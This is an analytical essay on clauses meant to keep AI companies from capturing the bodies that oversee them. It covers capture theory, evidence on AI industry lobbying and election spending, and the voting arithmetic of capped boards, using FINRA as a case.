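# Anti-capture clauses in the oversight of advanced AI

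## Capture, oversight bodies and the clauses meant to protect them

An anti-capture clause is a rule in an oversight body's founding law or charter, meant to keep the companies it oversees from taking control of it. In advanced AI, an oversight body is any public, private or mixed organisation that sets rules for the technology, tests it, or can restrict it. A clause might limit any one company's share of votes, keep recent company employees off the board, or require that the body's funding come from a source the companies cannot cut off.

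An overseer of advanced AI must be able to refuse the companies that know most about it. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, hold the models and much of the expertise for testing them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology law, names three conditions that make a sector prone to capture: fast innovation, a knowledge gap between industry and regulator, and highly concentrated resources. AI has all three. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI many of those people work for large companies with a stake in the outcome.

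Keeping the companies at a distance can reduce an overseer's capacity, meaning its staff, computing power, access to models, secure facilities and test methods. The companies are an obvious source of most of these. Judging a clause therefore means weighing the company influence it removes against the capacity the overseer loses.

### What capture means

The modern idea of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry with enough political power will ask the state to keep new rivals out. It usually prefers this to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share.

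Stigler's main example was trucking, which threatened the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. States allowed heavier trucks where farms owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks took less of the railways' business), and where roads were better. These variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

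Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He did leave his successors a method of inferring a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, rightly criticize this method, because every regulation moves money around and an analyst who looks for winners will always find some. They also show that some of the classic evidence for capture is thin. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to see things the railways' way. His letter shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

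Carpenter and Moss define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The regulation may go wrong in the text of the law or in how officials apply it. Anyone who claims capture has to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest specific enough for a critic to show it wrong;
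- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that some real cases of capture will not meet it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, comes closest to meeting it. By Stigler's account, the board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

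They also distinguish two degrees of capture, weak and strong. In notation that is not theirs, let *V* be a regulation's net benefit to the public relative to no regulation, and let *V\** be the net benefit it would have had without the industry's interference. Capture is weak when 0 < *V* < *V\**, meaning that the industry has made the regulation worse but the public is still better off with it. Capture is strong when *V* < 0, and the public would do better with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the rule and the agency. The classification depends on the effect on the public, whatever the regulator's motives. An official who thinks only of the industry's interests could still run a weakly captured agency, if the public gains something from its work.

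In the same volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. Their suspicion is informed, but nobody has measured the difference. If they are right, the usual remedy is to repair the regulatory system, and clauses that reduce capture without eliminating it are worth having.

Capture can make regulation stricter or weaker. Stigler worried about rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. This form may be more likely for AI, since most of the 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) feared weak rules or none more than excessive ones.

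Wei and colleagues offer a shorter definition for AI policy, in which capture is a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The definition drops the words "consistently or repeatedly", so a single bad decision can count, and it does not list intent as a separate element. By this definition, an oversight body is captured when industry influence makes it serve the industry at the public's expense.

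All of these definitions depend on "the public interest", which is their weakest part. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging it by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and asking whether policy has drifted from them towards industry. That works tolerably for medicines or banks. It helps much less with advanced AI in the United States, where legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. With few statutes to compare policy against, an accusation of capture will often be a disagreement about goals.

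### What falls outside the definition

Capture requires both industry influence over policy and a resulting loss to the public. If a company spends heavily against a testing requirement but the legislature passes it intact, the public has lost nothing, so this is not capture. A bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture either. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. This definition is too wide for judging clauses because it includes an engineer persuading a regulator to fix a faulty test.

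A regulator can rely on experts in good faith without being captured. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into the companies. But from outside, a regulator that has learned from a company can look much the same as one that has adopted its outlook. The difference lies in what the regulator later decides and whether it could have decided otherwise.

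Governments can also subvert an oversight agency without any help from industry, as when a president orders it to pass a favoured company's model or fail a critic's. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues on similar grounds for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under White House control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the income of established groups such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, which gives them reasons to pressure a central regulator. A clause that keeps AI companies off a board addresses neither problem, and may make both worse by removing people with a motive to resist.

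### A licensing rule as a hard case

Suppose a legislature requires a licence for training large AI models. Applicants must pass safety tests and pay a flat fee of $50 million. The tests prevent accidents, a gain to the public of 100 units. The fee drives small rivals out of business, and the lost competition costs the public 30, which leaves a net benefit of 70. A fee in proportion to revenue would have paid for the same tests and cost only 10 in lost competition, for a net benefit of 90. (All the figures are invented.)

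By Stigler's method this looks like capture, because the incumbents, the companies already among the leaders, benefited. On the later definitions, the answer depends on how the flat fee got into the law. If legislators chose it because it was simple to collect, the rule is badly drafted but is not capture. If incumbents pushed for it to keep rivals out, and their influence decided the vote, this is weak capture. Its size is 20, the gap between the rule the public got and the rule it could have had. The remedy would be to change the fee and keep the tests. If the loss from reduced competition had been 120, the net benefit would be minus 20 and the capture would be strong. If there were no cheaper way of paying for the tests, the rule would not be capture, however strongly the incumbents supported it.

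Real rules have this mixed character. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The American requirement that new drugs be safe and effective imposes costs that large firms can bear far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

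In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed federal AI legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on the pace of development. A sceptic may suspect capture, because an established company like Anthropic could absorb such duties more easily than a newcomer. But a motive is not evidence of capture, and the proposal has not yet become policy. The effect on small rivals would depend on which companies the law covered. Others object that the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and regards a slowdown as insufficient. A law like the one Amodei proposed could be corrosive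 capture if Casar is right about the public interest, or good policy that happens to come from a company if he is wrong.

### The bodies and the clauses

Five kinds of oversight body matter here:

- A government testing institute, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, examines models for the state and usually has no power to forbid their release.
- A statutory regulator has legal power to set and enforce rules, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines in the United States.
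- A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor.
- A private evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, tests models or audits a developer's safety practices, often by agreement with the developer.
- An international scientific panel assesses the evidence for many governments at once and leaves decisions to them.

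Mixed forms exist as well; the 2025 *Framework* proposes private oversight bodies that work under a statute.

An anti-capture clause needs an oversight body to apply to. President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord offers little for such a clause to apply to because it leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

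The clauses themselves also come in five kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of clause | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Limits one actor's share of votes, seats, funding or infrastructure | No company may cast more than 10% of the votes. |
| Exclusion | Bars a class of actors from a role | Nobody who worked for a frontier developer in the past three years may sit on the board. |
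| Independent funding and selection | Takes the power to pay or appoint overseers away from the companies | A public fund pays the evaluator, and a panel of judges picks it. |
| Division of authority | Splits tasks so that control of one body is not control of all | One agency writes the tests, another runs them, a third issues licences. |
| Entrenchment | Makes the other rules harder to change | An amendment needs three quarters of the votes in two successive years. |

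An existing selection clause governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees whose job includes holding the company to its public mission. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company chose the initial trustees, and the trustees in office appoint their successors. The company therefore doesn't choose later trustees, but its first choices influence every later appointment, and the trustees must still consult the company on certain matters.

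### What "stop" can mean

Advocates of these clauses say that they stop capture, and the word can carry three meanings.

The most ambitious aim is to make capture impossible, which no clause in the table does. A cap on votes leaves a company free to supply the data on which everyone votes, and an exclusion clause does not exclude an official who has picked up the industry's assumptions from years of reading its papers. Carpenter and Moss claim only that capture is preventable "at the margins". A stricter clause could forbid all contact, but that would also remove the model access and know-how that good testing depends on. In the earlier notation, the clause would close the gap between *V* and *V\** by lowering *V\**.

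A more modest aim than preventing capture is to make it more expensive. Suppose a favourable ruling is worth $10 million to a company, and winning over the one official who decides takes $2 million in future salary. The company then has a strong incentive to try. If a panel of seven decides by majority, the company needs four members and the cost rises to $8 million. A waiting period before officials may join the industry could push it past $10 million. But the same clauses would hardly deter a company for which the ruling was worth $1 billion, a realistic sum for a frontier developer, so designers of AI oversight cannot simply copy a deterrent that worked in a smaller industry.

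The remaining aim is to make capture visible so that voters, courts or legislators can act on it. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, a piece about the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends publishing decisions, how the body reaches them and the company's response. It goes too far in treating this openness as demonstrating that a body has avoided capture, since a captured body can publish too. Publication does supply evidence, including the kind that Carpenter and Moss find most often missing, a record of what the industry did. AI evaluators can legitimately keep some things secret, because a full test report could show people how to misuse a model. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests a workable rule, in which an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold, while the record still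 shows the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any material disagreement with the company. That record has to reach somebody with power to act, and Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives it under the White House accord.

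## How AI companies influence the people who oversee them

A clause can block a route of influence only if its drafters know the route exists. Two studies have catalogued the routes companies use to influence AI policy, one by interviewing experts and the other by coding news articles. Disclosures of lobbying and election spending show how much is spent on a few of them. This evidence identifies the routes much better than it measures what companies achieve through them. Neither study tried to establish how any AI policy would have differed without the industry's influence.

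### What policy experts reported

Most industry influence happens in private, so in January and February 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, one of them with a group, with experts who could see some of it. They found these experts through employers in government and civil society, published lists, web searches and personal referrals. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the European Union and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

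The interviewer showed each expert a table of mechanisms, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems, measures and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, appear at hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who then influence policymakers |
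| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and what they publish |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money or favours to elected officials |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Stall a regulator or a standards committee |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess |

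A company can set the agenda by publishing its own practice before any government has one. Experts worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for increasingly capable models, had this effect, as did companies' voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. Companies can also influence the standards by which they are judged. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, which draws attention away from effects on jobs and inequality. A former congressional staffer described companies steering arguments into technical detail, where officials are as poorly placed as someone disputing the military's statistics with the military. These practices need not be dishonest, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation often does good.

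Industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so their public positions are a poor guide to what they ask for in these meetings.

The experts disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry. Two thought it was not yet a major problem, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Companies also help pay for technical staff inside government. The former staffer thought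 that extra technical expertise made congressional offices somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, either because of industry influence or because the offices understood the subject better.

Most interviewees feared weak regulation, and their examples included companies' lobbying to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* offers some support for this view, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out rivals. Experts also feared lax enforcement. One grantmaker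 said technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and none thought that companies were then pursuing capture through governance structures, meaning the design, funding and mandates of the bodies that make and enforce the rules. This weakens the case for anti-capture clauses, most of which are rules about structure. But the finding offers little reassurance now, because in early 2024 no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so companies had few structures worth capturing.

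The counts measure the number of conversations in which participants treated a channel as important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. A gap as small as 10 to 9 means nothing in a non-random sample. The prompt table may have raised some counts, and people inside the companies might have given a different account. Still, 15 of 17 is a large majority, and the participants had quite different jobs. The low count for donations is now the most outdated result, as the 2026 elections made clear.

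### What news coverage recorded

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, worked mainly from published material. They built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms from earlier research, press reports and ten months of weekly expert discussions. It has five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own part of a company they regulate;
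- market influence, such as writing standards in an industry consortium;
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring or misreading existing law and retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, from funding research to playing down risks.

They then applied the taxonomy to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum because the articles concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters. The researchers searched Google News for periods around the final EU negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and got 24,629 results. They kept the 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in the title, cut these to 181 by reading the titles, and sampled 75 across the three periods.

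Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common patterns were attempts to influence public debate and avoidance of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. In 49 articles the coders also found a narrative used to justify the industry's conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

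With so little initial agreement, another team would probably have arrived at a total other than 249. The choice of articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters, and neither figure is good evidence of how often companies lobby. News agencies report lawsuits and fines, but a routine meeting with an official gives them nothing to report. "Antitrust" was also one of the title words that the researchers searched for. The sample therefore favors articles about conflict, which may partly explain why lawbreaking is so prominent in the results.

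The taxonomy also covers much more than companies gaining influence over an oversight body. It includes ignoring copyright law, for example, which may do real harm but does not by itself give a company any control over its regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture or its causes, and their results are best treated as a catalogue of reported conduct. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than this evidence supports.

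The catalogue is still useful for drafting clauses. It includes ten reported cases of the revolving door, and in four of them a public official held a stake in a company while in office. An exclusion clause limited to former employees would miss an official who owned shares in the company but had never worked for it. On agenda-setting, how companies frame the debate features prominently in both the articles and the interviews. The two studies are not fully independent, because Birhane and colleagues drew on the earlier interviews, but their main weaknesses differ, which makes the shared result more credible.

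### Lobbying money

Lobbying is the best-documented way AI companies influence their overseers, because American companies must disclose what they spend on it at the federal level. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that, according to filings for July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

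The three filings add up to $5.79 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from an American watchdog group, puts the same total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two under the lobbying statute. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the totals differ, so the individual filings are the safer figures. Despite the discrepancy, spending is clearly rising. POGO found that the three companies' combined spending had risen 61% in a year, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

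The money pays for a great deal of contact with government. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Some of this contact directly concerns oversight. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lobbying subjects included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The disclosures list the subjects discussed but not what the company asked for. Some AI companies favour more oversight, as POGO notes, so higher spending does not necessarily mean more opposition to it.

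### A contest the industry lost

Election spending is far larger. Much of it goes through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks of these committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic, wants stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million. Some donors also gave heavily themselves. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, and those of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and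 his wife at $50 million, most of it for Republicans.

The super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina even though Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Voters elsewhere elected Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of state AI laws in Colorado and California, to the House of Representatives.

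This refutes only the extreme claim that industry money always wins. Democrats did well across the country, so Graham might have lost regardless of what the AI companies' backers did. Win rates are no more helpful. By NDTV Profit's early count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were in safe seats.

AI money backed both sides in a June primary in New York. Alex Bores, the architect of that state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future, backed by industry opponents of regulation, had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million in his favour. Legislators who owe their seats partly to Anthropic's support may write strict rules and still give Anthropic's view of those rules more weight than it deserves. A clause aimed only at companies that oppose regulation would not cover this influence.

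Election records are also less complete than they look. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that an analysis by The Intercept found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The same analysis found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future preferred primaries, where it thought it could have more influence on candidates' approach to AI policy. If it is right about primaries, November's results understate its influence.

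### Which routes the clauses reach

Suppose that an oversight board has nine members, none of whom has ever worked for a frontier developer, and that companies have no votes. The board must decide how much computing power a developer may use in training before its model needs testing. Five developers have trained models with 2, 4, 6, 9 and 30 units. A threshold of 5 would cover three of these models, and a threshold of 10 would cover only the largest. The developers hold all the data on which models are dangerous, and their published safety policies all start at 10. The board votes nine to nil for 10. (The case is invented.)

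Four of the five models would go untested even though a cap on votes and an exclusion clause would both have worked as written. The public has lost nothing if the developers were right about the threshold, but the board has no way to check whether they were, and rules about who sits on the board or how they vote would not change that.

Most of the remedies Wei and colleagues propose for agenda-setting fall outside the five kinds of clause. They suggest bringing in groups from outside the industry before officials draft anything, and requiring companies to report information that the overseer can verify. They also want governments to build their own technical capacity, which independent funding could help pay for. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and many thought targeted measures could do little about officials' deference to people they admire.

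Companies can also bypass an oversight body by seeking to influence a higher level of government. The rival super PACs disagree about whether Congress should adopt a single national system that overrides state AI laws. Such a system could override a state law's anti-capture clause along with the rest of the law, no matter how large a majority the state required to amend it.

The table pairs each route of influence with the clause that comes closest to addressing it. A "seat or vote rule" is a cap or exclusion clause that governs who sits on the body and how much each vote counts.

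| Route | What a company does | Evidence in AI | Kind of clause aimed at it | Does a seat or vote rule touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Defines the problem and the options before the body meets | 15 of 17 interviews; prominent in news coverage | None directly | No |
| Seats | Places its people on boards and standards committees | Expert concern about industry's share of standards bodies | Cap; exclusion | Yes |
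| Money | Pays the overseer, or helps to elect those who set its budget | Good on amounts, poor on effects | Independent funding; cap on funding share | No |
| Staff | Hires officials or pays for government posts | Named cases; experts disagree on importance | Exclusion | Only for members of the board |
| Information | Withholds data or releases it selectively | 9 of 17 interviews | None directly; needs a legal duty to report | No |
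| Test design | Supplies the measures and methods | Examples from interviews | Division of authority, in part | Only at the final vote |
| Thresholds | Argues for limits that leave its models out | Reported lobbying over the EU's AI Act | Division of authority, in part | Only at the final vote |
| Infrastructure | Supplies computing power that others depend on | Academic dependence on company computing; little on overseers | Cap on infrastructure share; independent funding | No |
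| Amendment | Seeks a change to the clause or a law that overrides it | No example from interviews; the dispute over state laws comes closest | Entrenchment | Only if the body votes on its own rules |

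## Limits on the share of power one actor may hold

A cap is the most direct clause against a company holding too many seats or votes. Its drafters must decide what the cap measures and who counts as a single actor. The examples below suggest that most caps fail on one of these points, even when every member obeys the rule.

### What a cap counts

Votes are the easiest part of an actor's power to count, but someone with a seat also sees the papers, sits on committees and may influence the agenda. For example, the current chair of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokers, comes from Raymond James Financial, a member firm. He is one of 22 governors, but counting votes would miss his power under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* to put matters on the board's agenda.

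A cap can also apply to the resources an oversight body depends on, such as money, computing power or evaluations. A company with only 5% of the votes could halt safety tests if it supplied all the computing power for them. But a cap on resources can reduce how much the overseer has to work with. For example, three cloud companies might offer an overseer 60, 25 and 15 units of computing power, 100 in all. If no supplier may provide more than 35% of what the overseer uses, the smallest must provide at least 30%, so the overseer can use only 50 units (17.5, 17.5 and 15). With a 30% cap it could use none, because three suppliers could provide at most 90% of the total. A cap on votes does not directly reduce resources, because a company with fewer votes can still supply models and staff if it is still willing to.

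Limiting ownership does not necessarily limit votes. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that investors around the world own shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. He also allows share classes with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. In a company with 100 shares, a country might own 20 shares with one vote each, and a founder a single share with 1,000 votes. If all the other shares carry one vote, the country has 1.8% of the votes and the founder 91%. Bostrom offers his figures only as illustrations and would like voting rights to be widely spread, but his 20% limit would not achieve that.

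### Vote share and voting power

Even a cap on votes limits something other than power. Voting power is how often an actor's vote changes the outcome, and a common measure of it is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). To calculate it, list every combination of members that could pass a motion. In each combination, mark the members whose departure would make the motion fail. A member's index is its number of marks divided by everyone's marks:

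*β*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

where *s*ᵢ is the number of combinations in which member *i* is decisive.

On a hypothetical oversight board, developers A, B and C each have 30% of the votes and a public member, P, has 10%. A motion needs more than half the votes, and eight combinations of members have enough to pass one.

| Winning combination | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60% | A, B |
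| A, C | 60% | A, C |
| B, C | 60% | B, C |
| A, B, P | 70% | A, B |
| A, C, P | 70% | A, C |
| B, C, P | 70% | B, C |
| A, B, C | 90% | None |
| A, B, C, P | 100% | None |

Each of the three developers has four of the 12 marks, and the public member, P, has none. Each developer's index is therefore one third, and the public member's is zero. The public member can never change a result, even though every holder stays within a 30% cap.

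Real boards have had the same defect. One of Banzhaf's examples was Nassau County in New York, where in 1964 the six members of the county board had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass any motion, but the member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, had no power.

The share of votes needed to pass a motion can matter more than the cap. If the invented board required two thirds, two developers could no longer pass a motion by themselves, and all four members would have an index of one quarter, even though each developer has three times the public member's votes. If it required three quarters, only the three developers together could pass a motion, so each would have a veto and the public member's index would return to zero.

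The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic because members have allies and habits. But it describes what the rules make possible, which a designer needs to know before the body has any members.

A cap on each actor's share of power sets a minimum number of actors needed to pass or block a motion. If no actor may hold more than a share *c*, then *k* actors together hold at most *kc*. To pass a motion with quota *q*, they need *kc* ≥ *q*, so at least *q/c* actors must agree, rounded up to a whole number. To block it, they need a combined share of more than 1 − *q*, which takes more than (1 − *q*)/*c* actors.

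| Cap | Fewest actors to pass by simple majority | Fewest to pass by two thirds | Fewest to block a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Advanced AI has perhaps three to five leading developers. With a cap of 20%, three of them can pass a motion by simple majority, and two can block anything that requires two thirds. Such a cap would be reassuring in an industry with fifty firms of similar size, where a majority would need 26 of them.

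A lower cap on each developer helps only if someone outside the industry holds the remaining votes. Five developers capped at 10% each together hold half the votes. On a board with an even number of votes, that is one vote short of a majority, but it is enough to block any motion. To keep the five from blocking a two-thirds vote, the cap would have to be about 6.6%. A cap that low in effect limits the industry's combined share, and it would be simpler to write that limit into the charter.

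### The arithmetic of FINRA's board

FINRA's by-laws limit the industry's share of board seats by requiring more public governors than industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. In September 2024 the board had 23 members: 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in seats reserved for small, mid-size and large firms.

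The table shows how many votes each side needs from outside its own ranks if its governors all vote together.

| Situation | Public / industry / chief executive | Votes needed | Extra votes industry needs | Extra votes public governors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 12 / 10 / 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Two public seats vacant | 10 / 10 / 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Four public governors absent | 8 / 10 / 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
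| Full board, two-thirds rule | 12 / 10 / 1 | 16 | 6 | 4 |

When all governors are present, the industry governors need the votes of two public governors, or of one public governor and the chief executive, to win a vote. Two vacancies among the public governors would leave equal numbers on each side, and the chief executive could then settle any dispute between them. The by-laws forbid equal numbers, except when a governor is disqualified with six months or less left in the term.

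Industry governors could gain a majority more easily through public governors' absences than through vacancies in their seats. A meeting is valid if a majority of the board attends, including at least half of the public governors, and the board decides by majority vote at the meeting. If four of the 12 public governors are absent, ten industry governors voting together can pass a motion without any public governor's vote.

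A two-thirds rule lets the ten industry governors block a decision by themselves, since that takes only eight votes on a board of 23. FINRA requires two thirds of the governors in office to remove a governor, so the industry group could protect one of its own members from removal, but it would need six other votes to remove a public governor. A designer who adds a supermajority rule to protect the public's representatives will usually protect the industry's as well.

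This depends on whether governors vote in blocs. Suppose the ten industry governors always vote together, while each of the other 13 is equally likely to vote either way. The industry bloc would then decide the result in 8,164 of the 8,192 possible splits among the others, or 99.7%. A single public governor would be decisive 0.3% of the time, compared with 17% if all 23 governors voted independently. But if the 12 public governors also voted together, they would have a majority and the industry bloc would have no power. These are extreme cases, and the reserved seats for firms of different sizes make a united industry bloc less likely. Still, a public majority whose members vote independently has less power against a minority that votes together than its share of the seats would imply.

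### Composition drift

A seat limit can also weaken without any change in its wording. The FINRA board had 13 public governors in about 2017 and 12 in 2024, and FINRA's current list has 11. The number of industry governors has stayed at ten, so the public margin has fallen from three to one. The board met the rule each time, because the rule requires only that public governors outnumber industry governors and lets the board decide the number of public seats. With the chief executive included, public governors now hold half of the 22 seats, so they can no longer pass a motion alone.

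Conflicts of interest among public representatives can also move a board away from public priorities, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. FINRA's definitions make this possible. Someone who leaves a brokerage firm stops counting as industry after one year and may then take a public seat if no material business relationship with a broker remains, but the by-laws do not define "material".

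Stoltmann and Edwards make the most detailed criticism in *FINRA Governance Review*, which they wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. They found that public governors had often spent long careers at Wall Street firms. Their main example was William Heyman, then FINRA's chairman. He joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor, became "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, and worked for the same insurance company throughout these changes. By their account, he had served about 14 years, although the by-laws allow only two consecutive three-year terms. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned a brokerage firm.

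Stoltmann and Edwards had an interest in the dispute, and they documented the governors' careers rather than their votes. Their evidence shows that the label "public" had become a poor guide to a governor's background, but not that these governors sided with industry more often than others would have. FINRA replied, according to Financial Advisor, that every governor has to be unbiased and objective, whatever the classification. But if the classification made no difference, there would be no reason to require a public majority.

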